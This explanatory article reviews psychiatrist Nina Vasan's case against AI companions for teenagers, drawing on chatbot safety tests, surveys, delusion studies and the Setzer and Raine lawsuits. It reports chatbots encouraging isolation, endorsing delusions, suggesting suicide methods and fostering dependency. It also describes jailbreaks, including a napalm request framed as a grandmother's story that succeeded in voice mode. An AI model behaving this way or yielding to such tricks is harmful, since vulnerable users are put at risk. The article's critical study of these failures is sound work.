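# Nina Vasan on AI companions and young people's mental health

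## Vasan's role and the chatbot tests behind her statements

Nina Vasan is a psychiatrist at Stanford University who works on the effects of digital products on mental health. Since April 2025 she has argued that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Her argument relies on product tests that her laboratory ran with Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for parents and lobbies for laws to protect children online. She has made this argument in statements for press releases, press interviews, a Stanford question-and-answer article and a medical podcast. She does not appear to have published an opinion article on the subject under her own name.

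Stanford Medicine lists Vasan as a clinical assistant professor of psychiatry. She also founded and directs Brainstorm, the Stanford Lab for Mental Health Innovation, where psychiatrists use their clinical knowledge to help design and test technology. She has both criticised and advised technology companies. She helped Pinterest develop its "Compassionate Search" well-being feature, guided TikTok on healthy screen time, and worked with MLCommons, a consortium that builds standard tests for AI, on benchmarks for how safely language models handle mental health. She was also chief medical officer of Real, a digital mental health care company.

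The tests cover social AI companions and general-purpose chatbots. A social AI companion, such as Character.AI, Replika or Nomi, is a chatbot designed mainly to meet users' social needs. It typically talks about its own feelings and opinions, maintains a personality, and continues the "relationship" from one conversation to the next. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, is an assistant sold for many tasks, though some people also use it for company or comfort. However, Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT also counts as a companion when people use it for emotional support. Torney ran Common Sense Media's AI programs, so the meaning of the organisation's figures for "companion" use depends on which definition it applied.

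Both sorts are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when it would be right to disagree or warn them. This is partly because developers train their models using people's ratings of replies. People tend to prefer replies that match their own views, so the training rewards agreement. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI* (2025) explains that users of companion apps can also vote a companion's replies up or down, which pushes it further towards whatever pleases that user.

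### The companion apps, April 2025

Common Sense Media published its risk assessment of Character.AI, Replika and Nomi on 30 April 2025. The organization led the work and set the rating. Vasan and Darja Djordjevic, a fellow psychiatrist at Brainstorm, gave "input and guidance", according to the Character.AI report.

The testers opened some accounts posing as teenagers, aged 14 or 17, and others posing as adults. They then worked through a list of harms drawn partly from earlier research on relationships between people and chatbots: harassment and violence, manipulation and other mistreatment within a relationship, false information, verbal abuse and hate, and drugs and self-harm. At the time, Character.AI admitted teenagers, while Replika and Nomi set a minimum age of 18. Harrison Dupré stresses in *Stanford Researchers Say No Kid Under 18 Should Be Using AI Chatbot* that all three relied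 on users to state their own age.

A Character.AI companion engaged in sexual role-play with a test account whose stated age was 14. Other companions supported a 14-year-old's plan to drop out of school or proposed ways to torment someone on Instagram. When one tester described hearing voices, not eating and other symptoms of mania, the companion at first expressed concern but later responded enthusiastically to the idea of a camping trip away from other people. Every test account on Character.AI encountered companions that claimed to be real and to have feelings, although companions also said many times that they were not human. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, which summarizes the results across the apps, reports that when a tester mentioned friends who were worried about the relationship, companions advised against listening to them.

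Character.AI's protections for teenagers were weakest in voice mode. In text, a filter at first blocked a request for napalm instructions disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story. After the tester switched to voice, the companion gave the instructions. Harrison Dupré got the same result in a voice call with a different character, so at least this failure was not limited to one tester.

The guardrails sometimes held. Companions generally answered obvious signs that a user might self-harm with a hotline number or another suitable reply, most at first redirected talk of violence, and they disputed false claims about vaccines. Torney told Pluribus News that getting round the guardrails was "all too easy", and many of the printed prompts are things a teenager might type. But the napalm story is a well-known trick for defeating filters, and another prompt ordered companions to swear at and insult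 the user and stop trying to please, after which some guardrails seemed to drop away for a while. Results like these are better evidence of how the software withstands attack than of how it behaves in an ordinary chat.

Common Sense Media rates products against eight principles, on a risk scale from "Minimal" to "Unacceptable". Character.AI was rated "Unacceptable" on child safety, effectiveness and support for human connection, "High" on four others and "Moderate" on one. Common Sense Media rated it "Unacceptable" overall, and gave social AI companions in general the same rating for anyone under 18. In the organisation's press release *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Vasan said the products were "failing the most basic tests of child safety and psychological ethics".

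Under the method Common Sense Media now describes in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, reviewers estimate how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, then look up the pair in a grid. The overall rating is therefore not an average of the eight scores. A severe harm is rated "Unacceptable" even if it is infrequent, and "High" if it is unlikely. The reviewers acknowledge that they also apply their own judgement. The grid is a defensible way to treat dangers to life, but it requires some estimate of likelihood, and the Character.AI report gives neither the number of conversations nor any failure rates. Readers can inspect the worst replies but cannot check how common they were.

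The companies mostly responded by pointing to their age rules. Replika's chief executive told Harrison Dupré that the app was for adults only and that the company was exploring better ways to keep minors out. Nomi's founder agreed that children should not use Nomi or any similar app, but cited adults who credit Nomi with saving their lives. Character.AI did not reply to Harrison Dupré, but it described its self-harm protections to The Markup for *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025), without addressing the results.

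The Markup noted that Common Sense Media was also backing two California bills, one requiring chatbot makers to adopt protocols for conversations about self-harm and the other prohibiting emotionally manipulative chatbots for children. Brainstorm is not wholly independent of Common Sense Media, its partner. According to her Stanford profile, Vasan has served as a scientific adviser to Common Sense Media, and KJZZ (2026) describes Djordjevic as a senior scientific adviser to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the lab that now runs its assessments. These ties don't make the transcripts any less real, but they matter more for the choice of which transcripts to print and for a rating that rests partly on judgement.

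### Four general-purpose chatbots, November 2025

The second assessment examined how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI respond to teenagers with mental health problems. It took four months and thousands of interactions, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025). It was better documented than the first, because Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) names each model and the type of account. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on teen accounts with parental controls or supervision on, and Meta AI, then running on Llama 4, on teen accounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no teen version because its maker, Anthropic, requires users to be adults.

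The scenarios covered 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, and drew on what Brainstorm's psychiatrists had seen in patients. To judge a reply, the team asked whether the person might be in danger and what reasonable steps would help prevent harm. They tested each chatbot with single messages and with longer, multi-turn conversations in which symptoms came out gradually and often indirectly, as they tend to with real teenagers.

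All four chatbots handled single, explicit messages about suicide or self-harm much better than earlier versions had. They generally gave crisis numbers, took the statement seriously and urged the user to tell a trusted adult. In the longer conversations, they often missed what the researchers call "breadcrumbs", warning signs scattered over several messages. Gemini congratulated a tester who claimed to have built a tool that could see the future, although the tester had already described symptoms of psychosis. Several chatbots treated signs of an eating disorder as a stomach problem. Meta AI did worst and Claude best, but Common Sense Media gave this use of chatbots an overall rating of "Unacceptable" for teenagers.

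One pair of ChatGPT conversations became the standard example. In the first, a tester wrote plainly about cutting, and ChatGPT replied with sympathy, two crisis lines and advice to tell an adult. In the second, well into a longer conversation, the tester mentioned "scratching" as a way to cope, then asked for something to deal with the scars before swim team. ChatGPT recommended three pharmacy products and did not ask what had caused the scars.

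Common Sense Media suspects the gap exists because companies have trained their models heavily on obvious test prompts, so the chatbots answer those well but are unprepared for oblique remarks. Torney gave the Senate another explanation. A chatbot can work from only a limited amount of text, which includes both the company's safety instructions and the conversation so far, and a long conversation can crowd out the instructions. The scratching example fits either explanation, since the second conversation was both longer and less explicit than the first. To separate the two, a tester would have to put the same words at the start of one chat and at the end of another.

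Two other transcripts are easier to compare because testers told both Claude and Meta AI, in identical words, that time away from school would only be "like a semester". Claude linked the plan to an impulsive tattoo and other signs from earlier messages, grew more insistent, and pressed the tester to see a counsellor. Meta AI called a semester "a manageable break" and later asked where the tester would go first. The researchers concluded that the chatbots' shared weaknesses suggest "fundamental limitations of large language models" and not just choices by individual companies. Claude's performance fits poorly with that conclusion, at least in this scenario, because Claude is also a large language model and it connected the signs over a long conversation.

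Common Sense Media (2025) released the findings on 20 November with a statement from Vasan. Klein reported responses from two of the four companies. A Meta spokesperson said the tests came before "important updates to make AI safer for teens". An OpenAI spokesperson said the tests did not reflect the company's full safeguards, including local crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break and notices to parents when a teenager is in acute distress. Anthropic and Google did not respond.

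OpenAI has a point about the notices. Common Sense Media says it did not evaluate parental notification, and a warning to a parent could protect a child even if the chatbot replied poorly. But the system would have to detect the distress first, and the testers found that ChatGPT often failed to do so. They also looked at OpenAI's October 2025 update, which the company said had cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 to 80 percent. They saw more suggestions to talk to a trusted adult, but no sign of better detection beyond explicit suicide and self-harm. They had little time to examine the update, since the updated specification is dated 27 October and the report 14 November.

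Meta's reply is harder to assess without a retest. Meta had also said it fixed the problems found in an earlier test in August 2025, but Torney testified that his colleagues were still getting harmful replies from Meta AI on 12 September.

### What such tests can show

A transcript proves that a product can fail in a particular way, and one is enough to disprove a company's promise that the failure will not happen. It cannot show how often the failure happens, and neither 2025 report gives a rate. The closest figure comes from the August test of Meta AI, in which, according to Torney, only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm or suicide content triggered a proper crisis response. That is a bad result, but it covers only conversations that testers chose to hold, so it is little evidence of how many teenagers have such conversations.

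Surveys get closer to ordinary use, though they measure something milder. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about one in three teenage users reported feeling uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The survey also found that 72 percent of teenagers had used a companion at least once, and that about a third had done so for social interaction or relationships. In the November report, Common Sense Media wrote that three in four teenagers "use AI for companionship". If that claim rests on this survey, it goes well beyond what the teenagers reported.

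The testers did not try to determine whether the replies harm anyone. No real teenager took part in the conversations, and the November report expressly excludes long-term outcomes and whether young people act on advice to seek help. Evidence linking bad replies to harm in children has to come from clinical experience, research on adolescents, or the histories of particular users.

The companies have since replaced all four models tested in November 2025, and Robb, a co-author of Common Sense Media's survey, records that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat that same month. The 2025 results are therefore evidence of what companies were willing to release at the time, but only weak evidence of what a teenager would encounter in December 2026.

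Brainstorm and Common Sense Media worked together again in 2026 to test apps sold as mental health support. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps between January and April, and Brainstorm's psychiatrists reviewed every transcript. Wysa, which anyone can download, rated "Unacceptable". Of the two apps that schools provide, Alongside rated "Low" risk and Sonar, where trained people write every message with an AI's help, rated "Minimal". The other two disappeared from app stores around the end of testing and got no rating. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), which includes a statement from Vasan, reports that when testers simulated a crisis on either school app, a real person contacted the account's guardian within 15 minutes. The researchers attributed the difference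 between the apps to human oversight, not better AI. Even so, Alongside's software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a school counsellor who relied on that label could have missed it.

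## Why she says AI companions endanger adolescents

Transcripts can show what a companion said to a supposed 14-year-old, but Vasan needs a further argument for why such replies would harm a real one. She made it most fully in August 2025, when Sanford (2025) asked her in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* why adolescents face a special risk.

Vasan first points to the prefrontal cortex, which governs decisions, impulse control, social understanding and emotional regulation, and is still developing in the teenage years. Adolescents are therefore more likely to act on impulse, form intense attachments and test social boundaries. AI companions simulate intimacy with them, using lines such as "I dream about you". They are also sycophantic, and they get better at giving the answers a user prefers as they learn that user's tastes. Vasan attributes this to the profit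 companies make when users keep coming back.

The result is what she calls a frictionless relationship, without the difficulties of an ordinary friendship. She thinks it can give teenagers distorted ideas of intimacy and boundaries while they are still learning how relationships work. They might also turn to the companion to avoid difficult encounters with other people, and so become more isolated.

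Vasan told Sanford that "kids aren't irrational, and they know the companions are fantasy", although she had just said that the products blur fantasy and reality. Both statements can be true if the blurring is emotional, since a teenager can know that a companion is software and still feel that it is a friend. If she is right, a notice reading "this is not a person" would do little good, because teenagers already know that.

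Her point about the brain is the least controversial part of the argument, but it applies equally to social media or an older boyfriend. The case against companions in particular depends on sycophancy and the lack of friction. Sycophancy can be a by-product of training, without any plan to hook users. The claim that teenagers carry distorted expectations into their other relationships has much less evidence. According to Stanford Medicine's *In the News*, Vasan told CNN that, according to research, young people "are not hitting social and emotional milestones compared to previous generations". Even if that is true, the difference could have many causes besides companions, including social media.

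### Two examples of sycophancy

In the conversation that opens Sanford's article, a researcher posing as a teenage girl told an AI companion that she was hearing voices, and then that she was thinking about "going out in the middle of the woods". The companion replied that a trip for just the two of them sounded like "a fun adventure".

The reply would have been harmless if the girl had not mentioned voices, but she may have been psychotic and was proposing to go somewhere isolated. A friend who knew about the voices would have asked about them or told an adult. Vasan says companions respond this way because they follow the user's lead, even away from a sign of distress. In the similar camping-trip test, the Character.AI companion expressed concern at first, so it evidently could respond to such a sign, but it stopped once the subject changed.

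The companion in the first example overlooked a symptom, but Gemini endorsed one when talking with the tester who claimed to have invented a tool for predicting the future. It called the idea "incredibly intriguing", and when the tester compared the tool to a crystal ball, it answered "That's fantastic!" Vasan told Klein that the chatbot was "buying into the delusion that the user has". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, explain that such endorsement can be dangerous because people in the early stages of psychosis are often unsure whether their strange experiences are real or a sign of illness. A chatbot that takes the experiences seriously can convince them that they are real.

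Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot, so this example is weak evidence about companions as a type of product. Vasan gave Klein a separate explanation for general-purpose chatbots, saying they "don't really know what role to play" and switch between giving information, coaching and acting as a supportive friend. Companions don't have that problem because they are always supposed to be a friend.

### Mental illness and emotional dependency

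Vasan expects the harm to be worse for people with depression, anxiety, ADHD, bipolar disorder or a susceptibility to psychosis. They may already struggle with rumination (going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly), controlling their emotions or compulsive behaviour, and a companion that is always available and never objects can reinforce these problems. In her example, someone with depression confides that they are self-harming and the companion answers, "I support you no matter what," so the person feels supported and puts off treatment. Her colleague Djordjevic gave The Markup a somewhat different account, in which companions encourage risky acts, such as running away from home, and turn people against their real relationships.

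Vasan's best-known statement about psychosis, "What these bots are saying is worsening delusions, and it's causing enormous harm," was not about teenagers. She made it in June 2025 for Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*, after reviewing screenshots of ChatGPT conversations supplied by users' friends and relatives. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that he could access secret CIA files with his mind, and steered him away from mental health support. Vasan also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations reinforces delusions over time.

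Most of the users whose circumstances are clear from the article were adults, including husbands, a therapist and an attorney. The screenshots are good evidence that ChatGPT agreed with delusional statements. It is harder to tell from them whether the chatbot made the delusions worse, because that requires knowing how ill the person was before and how the illness would have developed without it. Futurism concluded that causation probably runs both ways. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the outlet that chatbots could "fan the flames" in someone already vulnerable, a more cautious claim than Vasan's.

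Vasan made her comments on emotional dependency in November 2025, when Character.AI was cutting off users under 18. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes a teenager who "cried over it for days" and a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the bots. "The difficulty logging off doesn't mean something is wrong with the teen," Vasan said. "It means the tech worked exactly as designed."

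That is a kind thing to tell a distressed teenager, and it fits her view that the incentives are to blame. But grief at losing a companion shows attachment, and dependency also means that the person finds it hard to stop and that the chatbot is displacing other people. Character.AI's chief executive said the company had seen teenagers using bots for hours at a time, which is some sign that they found it hard to stop. The article is less clear about displacement. One teenager used the app for comfort "when I can't talk to my friends or therapist", which sounds more like filling in for people who were unavailable than replacing them.

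Vasan discussed when reliance becomes a problem in *Your Patient Talks to an AI Every Night*, a 4 May 2026 episode of Stanford Medcast, a Stanford podcast for clinicians. According to the published description, the episode covers what is helping young people and what is worrying, and offers practical guidance on what clinicians should watch for, but the description doesn't list the warning signs. Her earlier statements suggest two that a clinician could ask about: whether the patient now avoids people they used to talk to, and whether the chatbot has delayed a visit to someone who could help.

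### Do chatbots cause distress, or attract distressed teenagers?

Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from surveys that question each person once. A teenager who became lonely through using a companion could give the same answers to such a survey as one who turned to a companion out of loneliness, which is a serious difficulty for Vasan's argument.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for a report published in July 2025. About a third found talking to companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and about a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. Yet 80 percent put real friendships first, and half distrusted AI's advice. James Steyer, the organisation's chief executive, described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The survey doesn't support that description of a whole generation,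 though a minority of teenagers may be doing so.

The Jed Foundation, a US nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, looked more directly at mental health. It collected data from more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) reports that 81 percent used AI in some form, 57 percent used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and 12 percent used it for friendship or companionship. Students who turned to AI for company or in hard times reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression, and less resilience, than other students.

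The foundation's researchers caution that this link does not show chatbots are to blame. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that each may reinforce the other, since talking to a chatbot may bring quick relief, but teenagers who rely on it may not learn to handle ordinary stress themselves. The students also came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, so they may not be typical of students nationwide.

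Some evidence suggests that young people's troubles often begin before they rely on AI. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports a Surgo Health survey in which young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in a group the researchers call "emotionally entangled" with AI. Young people facing discrimination, financial strain or a lack of family support were also more likely to rely on it for emotional or social support. Chatbot use is unlikely to be the main cause of bullying or a family's money problems, so these results suggest that troubled teenagers seek out chatbots. They don't show whether the chatbots then help them or make things worse.

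Young people would probably rate a chatbot's advice highly whether or not it was good, because people tend to like sycophantic replies. HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* describes a survey of 12- to 21-year-olds in which 92.7 percent of those who had asked AI for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. Parents and doctors often have no chance to judge the advice. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports a later survey in which 19.2 percent of the same age group had sought such advice in 2025, and nearly two-thirds of them had told nobody.

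The companies' favourite evidence of benefit is a study by researchers at Stanford's School of Education, which supported the idea that companions can relieve loneliness. The Markup reports that Common Sense Media, in its assessment, called the study limited because its subjects had used Replika for only a month. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to the assessment, which followed no real users. Vasan argues that the evidence of benefit is anecdotal and concerns users in general, not children. She told Sanford that she wanted more studies before deciding whether the apps are suitable for children, "given the harm that's already been documented", and that she expected to see both more benefits and more harms.

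Vasan asks for stronger evidence of benefit than she has for harm. That standard is reasonable for a product used by children, and medicine treats new drugs similarly, but it does not establish that companions make teenagers lonelier or more ill.

Stanford researchers working separately from Vasan's laboratory reached a more neutral conclusion in September 2026. *AI Companions* (Linthicum 2026), a report by Linthicum and six co-authors from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, drew on a workshop of researchers, companies and advocacy groups and on a study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. The possible benefits it lists include reduced loneliness, practice in social skills and support for people with few alternatives. It also warns that the design features behind these benefits can produce dependency, isolation and manipulation, and it leaves the net effect an open question. Anthropic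 co-organised the workshop and other chatbot makers took part, so the companies had some influence on the discussion. Still, the report calls on them to resist incentives to maximise engagement, much as Vasan does.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure teenagers' loneliness and symptoms before they start using companions, then follow them long enough to see which changes first. Character.AI's withdrawal from minors offered another way to test this. If companions isolate teenagers, heavy users who lost access and did not switch to another chatbot should have started spending more time with people.

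### Is the failure built in?

Vasan told Sanford that the abusive behaviour appeared so quickly in testing that it must be "somehow built into the core dynamics" of systems designed to please, and that companions are "wired to reward engagement, even at the cost of safety". But she also told Sanford that it was important to determine which apps are safe for which users, and told Futurism that no model should be released without rigorous testing. Those remarks make sense only if some products can be made safe enough. Her two positions are consistent if "built into" refers to how companies choose to design and sell chatbots rather than to a limit of the technology.

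Studies from 2026 support that reading, at least for delusions. Nicholls and colleagues role-played a depressed and withdrawn user called Lee, who gradually came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. They gave five models the same test messages with no previous conversation, after 50 turns, or after all 116 turns. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored below 0.3.

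With the longer history, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12, while the two safer models intervened more strongly. Nicholls and colleagues call the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure", and the lead author told Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* that it was "not an inherent property of the technology". Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did not do well, even though they came out within a month of the two models that did.

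The transcripts that Vasan saw in June 2025 came from real users, and Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on similar material in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots and had each model write new replies to the users' messages. Another language model then judged the replies. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false beliefs, in 50.3 percent of its replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6 percent. The chatbots' original replies showed it 86.2 percent of the time, but that figure is the wrong baseline because Moore and colleagues had picked those conversations for being harmful.

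Sycophancy improved less. GPT-5.4's rate was about 21 percent, lower than GPT-4o's but roughly the same as the older GPT-4 Turbo's. Not every behaviour improved. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or other attachment about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Nicholls and colleagues, however, had found that a longer history made the best models safer, perhaps because Lee's delusions were so blatant by the end that they were easier to recognise than those in ordinary transcripts.

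Even a model that recognises a user's illness may not send them to other people. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user slipping into psychosis. Four models never treated the messages as a sign of illness, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had praised the crystal ball. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the illness on day 7 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, and kept presenting itself as a source of comfort. The Claude 4.5 models recognised it between days 3 and 6 and usually told the user to take a break, though the researchers considered this premature in Claude Haiku 4.5's case.

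GPT-5.1's response is especially relevant to Vasan's worry about dependency, because a chatbot can be sympathetic and correct about a user's illness while encouraging that user to keep confiding in it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls said that design choices that increase intimacy and engagement could plausibly raise the risk of delusions, because people give more weight to what they hear from a chatbot they like. General-purpose chatbots don't need much of that intimacy, but it is the main thing Replika and Character.AI sell. The three studies show that the failure is avoidable in principle, but none of them tested a companion app, so they don't show that companion makers have avoided it.

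Better replies would not necessarily solve the problem of the frictionless relationship. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Cornell researchers Qian Yang, Ned Cooper and Ibrahim Emara argue that even a chatbot that never gives a bad reply could gradually crowd out a child's friends and family. The child might show no distress and find every chat helpful. Tests that grade individual conversations, including those Vasan helped run, would not detect this.

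## What she has said about suicides linked to chatbots

Vasan's comments on individual cases come from her August 2025 interview with Stanford Medicine. Sanford asked whether anyone had linked harm to a teenager or child to an AI companion. "Unfortunately, yes," she said, and described two cases.

The first was a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense emotional bond with a companion based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. Vasan did not name him, but the details match the case of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy who used Character.AI. She stated the bond and the death as facts, but cited his mother's lawsuit for the claim that the chatbot had started abusive and sexual exchanges with him.

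The other case involved Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcast host who was experimenting with Nomi. His companion, "Erin", suggested methods of suicide and encouraged him. According to Vasan, he had no existing mental health condition but found the replies disturbing, and when he reported them, Nomi's makers declined to add stricter controls, citing concerns about censorship. Nomi's founder later said the company had taken new safety measures, according to Sanford's article.

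Vasan concluded that "emotionally immersive AI companions, when unregulated, can cause serious harm", particularly to people who are distressed or psychologically vulnerable. This claim is fairly modest, since it leaves open how often the harm happens and whether Character.AI caused the boy's death. Nowatzki's case still does little to support it, because he was an adult who was not in distress and came to no harm. Like the test transcripts, his experience shows that a companion can encourage suicide, but not how that encouragement affects someone at risk. It adds something to those tests, though, because neither Brainstorm nor Common Sense Media chose his prompts.

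The same article describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Sanford's account relies on a lawsuit that Raine's parents filed the day before the article came out. Vasan does not appear to have commented publicly on Raine's death.

### The Setzer case

Setzer died in 2024. Hyler, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Columbia University, wrote in *The Trial of ChatGPT* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that Setzer had been in therapy and that his family knew he was struggling. Fortune (2025) reported that screenshots in the lawsuit show him and the chatbot exchanging highly sexualised messages.

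His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleges that he expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot moments before his death and that its reply encouraged him. Her lawyers argued that Character.AI was a defective product and that the company had recklessly released it to the public, including teenagers. They included Google in the suit because, they said, the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there.

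Character.AI told Fortune that it had a safety team moderating its characters and was adding more moderation tools. In court, the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. That argument could have defeated the claims even if the messages had contributed to the boy's death.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, as noted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. She also allowed the claims against Google to continue. Futurism reported that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional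 distress but kept the product liability claims.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The free-speech reasoning was also provisional. FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes the ruling, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

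Garcia and all the defendants agreed to settle before trial, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreement as a "settlement in principle" with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Unless the parties reopened it, no jury will decide whether Character.AI contributed to Setzer's death.

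### The Raine case

Raine, who lived in Southern California, died in April 2025. Psychiatric Times describes him as having a chronic illness and depression. He told his therapist that he wasn't having suicidal thoughts, but he discussed them at length with ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested a help line "again and again", but he found a way around its safeguards, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

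His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", validated his most self-destructive thoughts and isolated him from his family. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. The parents argue that the company therefore knew how serious the conversations were but failed to act.

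OpenAI first offered its sympathy, said that its newer model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, and promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. In November 2025 it said in court that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It added that, by his own account to the chatbot, Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. These details come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

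The 100 referrals suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger many times and still continued the conversation. If the Raines are right, the failure in this case came after ChatGPT had detected the risk, whereas in the "scratching" test it missed the warning sign. Hyler points out that chatbots, unlike therapists, do not alert parents or emergency services.

Raine's history makes it harder to say that ChatGPT caused his death, because he might have died even if he had never used it. But his history doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect. Vasan's warning is mainly about people who are already vulnerable, and OpenAI's description of Raine puts him in that group.

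OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and got past the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions. Hyler writes that ChatGPT had suggested such a pretext. If so, it is hard to blame Raine alone for getting past the safeguards.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public. The messages surrounding the quoted excerpts could help either side. OpenAI has an interest in saying that the excerpts mislead, but the family's lawyers also have reason to quote the worst passages.

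No trial date, settlement or ruling on the merits had been reported in the Raine case by December 2026. The Superior Court of California's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), grouped the case with 11 other suits for coordinated proceedings and paused all 12 until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

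Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety.

### What individual cases can prove

No court has found that a chatbot caused either boy's death. The January settlement doesn't show that one did, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial.

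Even a full trial might not identify a single cause, since suicide rarely has one. Hyler considers access to lethal means the "decisive variable" in Setzer's death and treats the chatbot's messages as part of the context. Vasan's short account mentions neither the access to means nor the boy's earlier difficulties.

Hyler's view is compatible with Vasan's claim that companions can cause serious harm. Access to lethal means helps explain why a crisis was fatal, but not why it happened that night, and the chatbot could have contributed to that. Hyler says that a chatbot can lower inhibitions or romanticise suicide, and that AI is now a factor psychiatrists cannot ignore. His ranking of the causes is a clinical judgement based largely on press reports, not on a study. It is still useful to parents, because making the home safer protects a child in a suicidal crisis whether or not a chatbot is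 involved.

Other commentators are less cautious about cause. In *LLMs and mental health*, a post on a BMJ blog, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) write that Raine's conversations "show the impact that LLMs can have on vulnerable populations". The conversations show what ChatGPT wrote to a vulnerable teenager, but establishing its impact would also require some idea of what he would have done without it, or with a chatbot that had responded better.

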